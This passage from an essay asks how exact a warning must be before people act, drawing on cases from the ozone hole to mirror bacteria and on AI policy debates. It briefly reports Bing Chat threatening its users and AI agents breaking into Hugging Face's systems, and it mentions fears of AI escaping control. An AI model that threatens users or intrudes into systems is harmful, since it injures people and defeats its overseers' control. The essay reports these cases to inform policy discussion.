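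Scientists didn't know at first that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Some thought winds were bringing up air with less ozone, and others blamed the solar cycle. On 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying into the hole to find out which explanation was right, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, the researchers announced that chlorine was very probably responsible. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

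The protocol was a much larger step than writing a letter or paying for an experiment, so the lack of an exact prediction is a more serious objection here. But governments agreed to review the controls as the science improved, so they did not have to get the amount right the first time, and manufacturers could develop substitutes in the meantime. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had said in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1988, it announced that it would stop. The 13-year gap suggests that a company can take a long time to accept evidence against its own product if it decides which evidence is reputable.

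The UN's environment programme has estimated that action on CFCs since 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract, according to slides published by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). The estimate comes from comparing the real world with a modelled one in which nobody acted, so it is much less certain than the chemistry. The warning was worth giving even if these figures are ten times too high. Under the strict standard, Molina and Rowland could have published their two reactions but not what they feared the reactions would do.

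### Recombinant DNA

The ozone warning correctly identified the hazard but was vague about its size. The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s seem to have been mostly wrong about the hazard, and people still disagree about whether they behaved sensibly.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to use it to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. They said that the hazards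 were potential and that there was little data on them.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and some required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. By then researchers had learned that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. In one test, bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus rarely infected mice.

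Sceptics have better evidence on recombinant DNA than on the year-2000 problem. Regulators gradually removed the precautions from most experiments, biologists went on to do a vast number of them, and the feared epidemics of escaped tumour genes did not occur. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted signing it.

The rules also hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England because of American restrictions on human DNA. The experiment failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. A rival group working with the new company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and succeeded that summer.

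Decades later, Berg argued that the episode had been a success because scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves, and the research had flourished as a result. His claim is hard to test, since nobody knows what politicians would have done if they had learned about the experiments some other way. But he was surely right that in 1974 nobody could tell the harmless experiments from the dangerous ones, and that the way to find out was to do some of them carefully.

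Judging the pause and the rules separately resolves much of the disagreement. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months, which was a small loss, and biologists used the time to work out what they were afraid of. The rules inconvenienced researchers for several years, and the government could have relaxed them sooner. Requiring exact predictions would have prevented that inconvenience only by ruling out the question that Berg's colleague asked him.

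### Mirror bacteria

Nobody can yet make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the ordinary ones. In December 2024, scientists published a warning about them in *Science*. They first wanted a global discussion, as the title of the accompanying press release indicates, *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). The strict standard, which requires exact predictions before any discussion, would have ruled this out.

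Thirty-eight researchers from ten countries warned about the risks of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. They were most confident that enzymes and parts of the immune system recognise molecules by their shape and often fail to recognise mirror images. They argued that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might therefore not affect mirror bacteria, and that people, animals and plants might have little defence against infection. They supported the argument with a 299-page technical report and thought that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least ten years away.

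The idea dates back to at least 1992. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a workshop, quoted a letter published that year in *Science*, according to which mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and people should think about this in detail before they started. It took 32 years for a large group of scientists to follow that advice. By then, researchers had become much better at making mirror-image molecules, so the possibility of making mirror life was more credible when the group gave its own warning.

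Other scientists have since raised doubts. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports on a September 2025 workshop in Washington. One participant thought significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating organism. Participants disagreed about how the immune system would respond, and didn't know whether mirror organisms could find enough food in the wild or whether predators would leave them alone. One speaker called it premature to settle on ways of reducing the risk. These are individual opinions, not a collective conclusion. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the workshop. Its advisers include eleven of the people who gave the warning, so it is to the fund's credit that the doubts were aired.

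The full prediction is also too risky to test. In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times, researchers at the National University of Singapore accept that many of the risks are extrapolations, and that people could confirm some of them only by creating the organism. Anyone who insists on seeing that evidence first is therefore asking for someone to create the organism and risk an accident. But scientists can test parts of the argument safely, for instance by studying how immune systems react to harmless mirror-image molecules, and several people at the workshop wanted them to do so.

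Governments have responded more quickly than in the earlier cases. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" in a brief published by the United Nations University. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advised American officials to begin slow measures such as laws and treaties at once, and not to count on coping with the organisms afterwards.

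There is still no binding, near-worldwide ban on mirror bacteria, and many of the funding rules don't cover private money. But the scientists who gave the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make the bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

Acting on this warning is easier to defend than acting on most because so little would be lost. As the Singapore researchers point out, a mirror bacterium would have hardly any practical use, whereas mirror-image molecules are already useful, and one drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of reversed amino acids. In the action threshold, C is what would be lost by never making the organism, which is so little that even a small chance of disaster justifies the decision. C rises as regulators forbid earlier steps, since these also lead to medicines. Scientists now disagree about whether to forbid those earlier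 steps, and better estimates of the danger would help them decide.

Some researchers are already preparing in case efforts to prevent mirror life fail. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes a proposal from two British universities to detect mirror organisms by how they affect twisted light. The researchers, who haven't tested the method yet, call mirror life a "low-likelihood but high-severity" threat. After two years of discussion, nobody can yet describe the risk much more exactly than that.

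### Grey goo

Grey goo is the best-known warning about technology that its own author came to regret making. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build copies of themselves from raw materials. He calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, a single machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days the machines would outweigh the earth. He added that they would run out of chemicals long before that, but most people forgot this caveat.

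Drexler's warning was the most exact of the warnings here, down to the hour, but the exactness came only from arithmetic. He had chosen the doubling time of 1,000 seconds as an illustration, and nobody knew how to build the machine. Szilard used the same kind of doubling, and his figures were more useful once physicists could measure how many neutrons uranium gives off.

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote an article in *Wired* that made "grey goo" famous as a danger, in which self-replicating machines would eat the living world. Engineers then began to examine the idea more closely. Robert Freitas calculated that if the machines worked fast, they would give off enough heat for people to notice them. If they worked slowly enough to warm the earth by only about 4°C, they would need about twenty months to finish. In 2004 Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing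 would not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop-sized factory could make things without being able to survive in the wild, so a runaway replicator would have to be built deliberately, and with difficulty. They thought people should worry more about cheap new weapons. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

Nordmann could count the grey goo scare in his favor, since people spent years afraid of a machine that nobody has built. But it wasn't quite a false alarm, because Drexler and Phoenix said the accident was unlikely without saying that replicators were impossible. Nielsen thinks some form of grey goo is plausible and notes that something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when early microbes filled the air with oxygen. Mirror bacteria would be another self-copying thing that other organisms might be unable to eat.

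The fear also faded because engineers discussed it. Nobody can explain why a factory is safer than a free replicator without first asking what a free replicator would do. The discussion also made ordinary nanoscience sound ridiculous or sinister, which Nordmann and Rip worried about.

### Fears that physicists could calculate

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire by making the nitrogen in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot gas would lose it as radiation. They made assumptions that favoured ignition, such as that nearly every suitable collision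 of nitrogen nuclei would lead to a reaction, and found that the losses were still greater at every temperature they considered.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* didn't claim to prove beyond doubt that a bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. It ended by recommending further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experiments to support it. The study is still a good example of how to respond to an inexact fear. Teller had a mechanism and a question but no prediction, and that was enough for his colleagues to start investigating.

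Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, worried that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the earth, and in 2008 two of them sued in Hawaii to stop it. The critics had a good objection to the argument that cosmic rays already cause such collisions without harm. Anything a cosmic ray creates would shoot straight through the earth, whereas a collider smashes two beams head-on and might leave a black hole moving slowly enough for the earth's gravity to hold it.

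In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the concern that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays also hit white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. If such collisions could create dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed, but astronomers can see many very old ones. No such black hole appeared after the collider started up, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

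These two cases show that taking a distant disaster seriously can require little effort, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that such worries are silly. A handful of physicists spent some months on calculations, and nobody had to cancel the collider. The critics were wrong about the danger, but to answer their objection the physicists had to find a better argument than the one they had started with. If the collider's defenders had simply demanded an exact prediction, they could have won the argument quickly, but they would have known less about whether the machine was safe.

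Well-tested theories and many natural experiments in space helped physicists. Biologists have less theory and evidence to draw on for mirror bacteria, and people who worry about superintelligent machines have even less.

### Counting the false alarms

We can't tell from a few famous cases how often alarms are false. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards such as asbestos, where people failed to act on warnings. Its editors also wanted to include false alarms. They had looked for some before the first volume, published in 2001, and had invited industry to submit examples, but found none they thought strong enough. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the year-2000 problem as one they considered for later.

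For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched more thoroughly. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, and compared each with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. They called a case a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk wasn't there. The chapter builds on an article in a scientific journal, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The 88 cases in their list divide as follows:

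| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| The jury is still out | 32 |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The real risks include acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which some critics had called scares. The four false alarms are all American: a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the government's reluctance to allow irradiated food, extra planting in 1971 to guard against a maize disease that did much less damage than expected, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

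The swine flu case is the most instructive because the officials had good reasons for concern. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made twelve soldiers ill at a camp in New Jersey, and one died. It resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Three popular theories about flu suggested an epidemic was due, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire country.

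About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials rejected this, reportedly during a coffee break, because they thought it would take too long to hand out the vaccine. They may have been right, since the flu of 1957 had arrived before most people could be vaccinated. But although they had enough evidence to justify making a vaccine, they had less to justify giving it to 200 million people. Two small studies soon suggested that the virus was mild,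 and the officials still carried on.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their critics have some good replies. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the earlier article's criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst about a chemical as a precaution, and he accused the researchers of treating such assumptions as facts. Their list does contain some surprises. It counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food agencies generally consider the flavouring safe.

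*The perils of precaution*, by the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objects to the large "jury is still out" category, which includes genetically modified crops in general. The objection has some merit, but the paper wrongly says that the category also includes the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Hansen and Tickner put the vaccine among the alarms without regulation, and they say clearly that large studies found no link with autism.

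The share of false alarms depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. It is 4 out of 88, or about 5 per cent, if none of them is a false alarm, and 36 out of 88, or 41 per cent, if all of them are and regulators acted on each. Some of the undecided cases have become clearer since. Mobile phones were one of them, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between using them and brain cancer. People who quote the study tend to omit this uncertainty. Garnett and Parsons (2017) write in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* that all but four of the cases were real risks or undecided, which leaves out the 24 in the other three categories.

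The definition also suits a study of regulation better than a study of warnings. No government banned the MMR vaccine, so by that standard the scare about it doesn't count as a false alarm, though it persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Anyone deciding how freely people should talk about hazards would want to include it, because it was a false alarm that did harm through talk alone. It is probably the best example for people who want stricter rules about what others may say. But the original study's fault was claiming far too much from twelve children, not failing to make an exact prediction, and other scientists could refute it because it named a vaccine and an illness.

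A more basic problem is that the 88 cases are a sample of complaints about warnings, not of warnings in general. If only 4 of those complaints hold up, then the people who complained were usually wrong, but that is very little evidence of how often a new warning is right.

### What chosen cases cannot show

The stories of the bomb and the ozone layer show that an inexact warning can be worth hearing. But no number of such stories can show how often inexact warnings are right, because people chose the stories knowing how they ended.

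Histories can make early warnings look more accurate than they were, because people are more likely to remember the correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts gave 1,000 warnings about new technologies over a century, and 50 were right. Historians remember 40 of the 50 because something terrible happened, and 10 of the 950 wrong ones because the panic was funny. A reader of their books would find 50 warnings, of which 80 per cent were right, when the true figure was 5 per cent. Many people know that Szilard worried about atomic bombs in the 1930s, but hardly anyone could name a physicist from that decade whose fears came to nothing.

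People who dismiss warnings are also remembered mostly for their mistakes. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is famous because he was proved wrong within a few years. Many other scientists must have correctly dismissed an alarming idea as nonsense and got no credit for it. Collections of foolish dismissals therefore make sceptics look worse than they are, and collections of failed prophecies, usually with *The Population Bomb* near the front, do the same to people who give warnings.

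Successful warnings can also be forgotten. If a chemist tells her employer that a new solvent looks dangerous and the company quietly chooses another, historians have no disaster to study. Even a public warning that people heed may later look like a false alarm, because the harm never happened. So nobody can correct the record just by assuming that warnings were right less often than it suggests, since some of the missing cases would count in their favour.

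The European agency asked contributors to its first volume to judge each case by what was known at the time. That makes the individual histories fairer, but it doesn't correct for how the cases were chosen. The volume covered hazards that had turned out to be real, so it could show that people had acted too late, but not how many similar warnings they had been right to ignore.

A better study would choose the warnings before looking at the results. It could take every letter in *Science* between 1970 and 1990 that warned about a new technology, record how exact each one was, and then find out what happened. This would show whether exact warnings did better than vague ones, which defenders of the strict standard need to know and can't learn from the famous cases. The study would still miss warnings that were given privately and acted on, such as when an engineer told an owner about a wet patch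 and the owner put in a drain.

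## What law and AI policy require before acting

An owner can put in a drain simply because an engineer is worried, but a regulator needs legal authority to order one, and the owner can sue if he thinks her evidence is too weak. Courts have therefore had to decide how much a government must know about a hazard before it can make people spend money to address it. It would be odd to require the same proof for every response, since talking about a danger costs other people almost nothing, studying it or making companies disclose it costs them a little, and banning a product may cost them a great deal.

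### Leaded petrol

Companies began adding lead to American petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. By the 1970s everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in large doses, that people could absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But nobody could show how much harm this lead did by itself, because people also swallowed lead in their food, and some children ate flakes of old lead paint. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years, and the companies sued.

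The Clean Air Act let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. In *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976), five of the D.C. Circuit's nine judges rejected both readings. Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it. He also wrote that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so a small chance of grave harm can count as a danger. The action threshold likewise falls as the possible loss grows.

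Wright explained why the EPA could not wait for better evidence. Americans had been breathing lead at then-current levels for at most 20 years, and the effects might take a lifetime to appear. Researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, because everybody breathed the same kind of air. They also couldn't ethically give people large doses of lead to get a quicker answer.

Ethyl wanted the EPA to show that lead from cars was dangerous by itself. Wright answered with an example in which car exhaust gives a person 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and food gives her another 30. Neither amount alone would endanger her, but 60 would. On Ethyl's reading, the EPA could not act against the exhaust, and by the same argument, no other source of lead could be regulated either.

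The judges allowed the EPA to rely on incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to explain its reasoning. Before banning an additive outright, it also had to find that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. Congress required more proof in another part of the same law, where acting would cause more disruption. The EPA needed evidence of actual harm to health before it could begin setting national air-quality standards, because every state would then have to draw up plans to meet them.

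Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, roughly in step with the amount of lead in petrol. This was good evidence that exhaust had been a major source, and nobody could have obtained that evidence without first cutting the lead in petrol.

### Benzene

The companies did better in a case about benzene, a chemical in petrol and many solvents. Several studies had found leukaemia among workers who breathed a lot of it, including Turkish shoemakers exposed to 150 to 650 parts per million. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the legal limit in American workplaces from 10 parts per million to 1, without finding that 10 was dangerous. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as companies could manage.

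In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. In a passage that only two other justices joined, he added that this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

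These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) reads the decision more strictly, as an order to quantify the risk and then judge whether it is significant, but even on this reading an estimate is enough. In practice, OSHA has largely followed this approach, treating one in a thousand as a benchmark.

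The demand for an estimate led to a much better justification for OSHA's limit, but it also delayed the limit. OSHA reexamined the evidence and calculated that working for 45 years at 10 parts per million would kill about 95 workers in every thousand, far above Stevens's one in a thousand. It issued the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. The court was not responsible for all of these deaths, since OSHA took seven years to do its calculations.

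Stevens also suggested that an agency could require monitoring on weaker evidence than it would need to set a stricter limit. If OSHA could justify a limit of 5 parts per million but no lower, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less. The results would show whether the limit was too high, and companies could move unusually sensitive workers before they suffered permanent damage.

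### Principle 15

The best-known international rule about acting without proof is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. The declaration is not legally binding, and states are to take precautions only according to their capabilities.

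Principle 15 only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. It doesn't require governments to stop anything that might be dangerous, though people often read it that way. A government may still do nothing because the damage would be minor and reversible, or because the proposed measure isn't cost-effective. The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat. Estimates are still necessary, since nobody can call a measure cost-effective without some idea of how much harm it would prevent.

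Some activists wanted a stronger rule. In 1998 a group meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, declared that the people who propose an activity should bear the burden of proof. This resembles OSHA's policy on cancer-causing chemicals, which the Supreme Court rejected. If the Wingspread rule requires proof that nothing will go wrong, it is as impossible to meet as the exact-prediction standard, because no inventor can prove that a new machine will never hurt anyone.

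### Science, not science fiction

The same argument about proof is now taking place in AI policy. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, is a prominent advocate of a high standard. Before an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she said that policy should follow "science, not science fiction", according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’* (2025). She wanted governments to focus on what AI is now, not on visions of utopia or apocalypse, and to understand that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers not to let sci-fi sensationalism shape* reports that she repeated the warning at the summit and asked for more investment in universities and open-source projects. In Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, she says that existential worries are not her priority and that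 she is more concerned about risks that are "here and now".

Li's strongest argument is about the harm bad rules would do. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take steps to prevent catastrophes. Li argued in *Fortune* that its rules on liability and shutting down models would discourage companies from releasing the open models that university researchers depend on. If the feared catastrophe was imaginary, the public would lose that research without becoming safer. In a PBS interview (2025), she listed possible benefits of AI, including new drugs, safer hospitals and maps of biodiversity.

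A rule can also address a real harm but cover the wrong cases. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model, R1, that reportedly cost far less. Even someone who agreed that some models were dangerous had reason to doubt that the bill's cost threshold identified them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against this view and quotes Newsom and several others who hold it. One of the others is Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to understand the "marginal risk" of AI before they depart from existing rules. Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000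 amateurs who tried to make a poison would succeed with a search engine, and 11 with a chatbot. The marginal risk is then one extra success per 1,000 amateurs. A legislator who blamed the chatbot for all 11 would greatly overestimate what banning it could achieve.

Li also signed a 2024 article with 16 other researchers, including Arvind Narayanan, that asked for a high standard of evidence only when governments pursue "highly committal" policy. This rule is sensible and falls far short of demanding exact predictions. But people can ask for more evidence about any harm, including those Li wants governments to concentrate on. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford centre, called rules against AI discrimination a solution in search of a problem because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of such discrimination.

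An AI system can do damage without being conscious, though Li is right that chatbots are not conscious. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had been discussing this kind of harm long before anyone could have said exactly how it would happen.

Her advice seems to have suited the mood at the Paris summit. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political theorist Rob Reich, who attended, thought the summit marked a major shift in AI governance from risk and safety towards opportunity and national self-interest.

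### Evidence that nobody has collected

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that policy needs evidence, but they object that the evidence people have is a biased sample of what they need. Some of the missing evidence is secret. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes insulted and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining how it happened, so other developers could learn little from it. Other harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly racist statements, and train it not to, but the same model may still associate some groups of people with worse jobs or more crime.

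Another gap concerns things that have not happened yet. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The full story supports their point even better than their short account suggests. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights and feared that the seals would work worse in the cold. The night before the launch, they advised against it. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that managers had asked him to quantify his concern and that he couldn't, because he didn't have the data. He felt that the engineers had to prove it was unsafe to launch, when normally they would have had to prove it was safe.

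Boisjoly could explain how cold could make a seal fail, but he could not give the temperature at which it would. Delaying the launch to a warmer day would have been a minor setback compared with losing the shuttle. His managers needed only a rough estimate to see this, but they asked for a precise one.

### Tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules that would hurt them. Researchers had good evidence by the early 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General formally said so. A cancer doctor nevertheless told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". The first compulsory warning on American cigarette packets, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous".

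*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed that their products were harmful. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. This conduct led to a 1998 settlement with American states, which required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in the first 25 years.

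Oil companies also played down risks they had been warned about. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later made warming projections, of which 63 to 83 per cent proved accurate, depending on the scoring method, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger from fossil fuels, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

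Casper and colleagues ask readers to match three quotations to a tobacco hearing, a paper against climate action and a letter against SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but that doesn't show that all three speakers were wrong to ask for more evidence. The doctor at the 1965 tobacco hearing was wrong because good evidence already existed, not because he had asked for it. Someone who says the same about an AI catastrophe may be right that good evidence is missing. People also asked for more evidence about saccharin in similar terms, and regulators now agree with them.

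S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He knew the tobacco industry well, but "always" is too strong, because the officials who vaccinated 40 million Americans against swine flu in 1976 would have done better to ask for more proof first.

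A better test is whether the person asking for evidence helps people obtain it. The tobacco companies paid for research that made the danger look uncertain and hid the research that didn't. A sincere sceptic would want the companies' files opened. Casper and colleagues also point out that 5 of the 17 researchers who signed the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Li, for example, had co-founded the AI company World Labs. The omission deserves criticism, but it doesn't affect whether the article's argument is sound.

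### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 measures:

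- **Governments** would set up institutes to study AI risks and keep a register of the most advanced models.
- **Developers** would have to document each model's size and intended uses, their own risk assessments, assessments by independent outsiders, plans to reduce the risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power, and procedures for shutting a model down.
- **Other people** would get access to the results. Officials would receive the full documents and the public an edited version, and courts could compare a company's practices with those of its rivals.
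- **Further rules** would require labels on AI-generated content and reports of serious incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.

As of February 2025, the United States had put only the first of these measures into practice, by setting up an institute. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined let courts compare companies' documents.

Their best argument is that companies have a reason to avoid finding or recording dangers when nobody requires them to write anything down. They quote a lawyers' guide warning companies that if an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design fault, the email may later help someone sue them. A company can therefore protect itself by not looking for dangers, or by telling its engineers to discuss them only in person. If the government also refuses to act without strong evidence, the company that looks hardest for dangers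 produces the evidence for rules against itself. The employer of the engineer with the wet patch might prefer not to receive her report.

They dismiss the costs too quickly. They call the risk that some companies will have to do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms from AI. This is fair for registering a model, which might take an afternoon, but an independent risk assessment could be expensive, especially for small companies. Gathering evidence is also worthwhile only if it could change what somebody does, which it can't if a ministry receives thousands of pages and has nobody to read them.

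One reply to the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation is that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is mostly right, although frightened politicians can also misread a report. That risk is a reason to publish the methods along with the findings, but it only weakly justifies keeping the public from learning what companies already know.

### Predictions as evidence

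After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a group that would advise California on AI. The group's June 2025 report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, uses a surprisingly broad definition of evidence, given Li's views. They include predictions, computer models, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and historical comparisons, as well as harms already observed. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

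The nuclear example supports their point, but it makes prediction look easier than it usually is. By 1945 physicists had measured how uranium behaves and had a well-tested theory, yet they still disagreed widely about the size of the first explosion. People who predict that AI systems will escape human control have no comparable theory. Their models and simulations provide much weaker evidence, and the working group itself describes the science of testing AI as immature.

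Its example from the history of the internet is closer to AI. In 1976 researchers warned that the complexity of most operating systems made security very hard to achieve. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet, but it copied itself out of control and affected 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were expensive to remove, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Nobody in 1976 could have predicted Morris's program, but a warning that insecure machines would be easy to attack was exact enough to justify designing safer ones.

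Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that governments focus on marginal risk, as Casado does, and that they introduce many of the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues want. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do next than their slogans suggest. In September 2025 Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The law could pass without anyone estimating how likely such a catastrophe was, and it doesn't forbid companies to build any particular model.

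Governments can still act too early or too late. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden improvement in the technology may leave them unable to respond. The 2026 edition describes the same problem. Which mistake is worse depends on whether people can undo it. For example, a legislature can repeal a useless reporting rule the next year, but it has no way to recall an open model that a million people have downloaded.

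### If-then commitments

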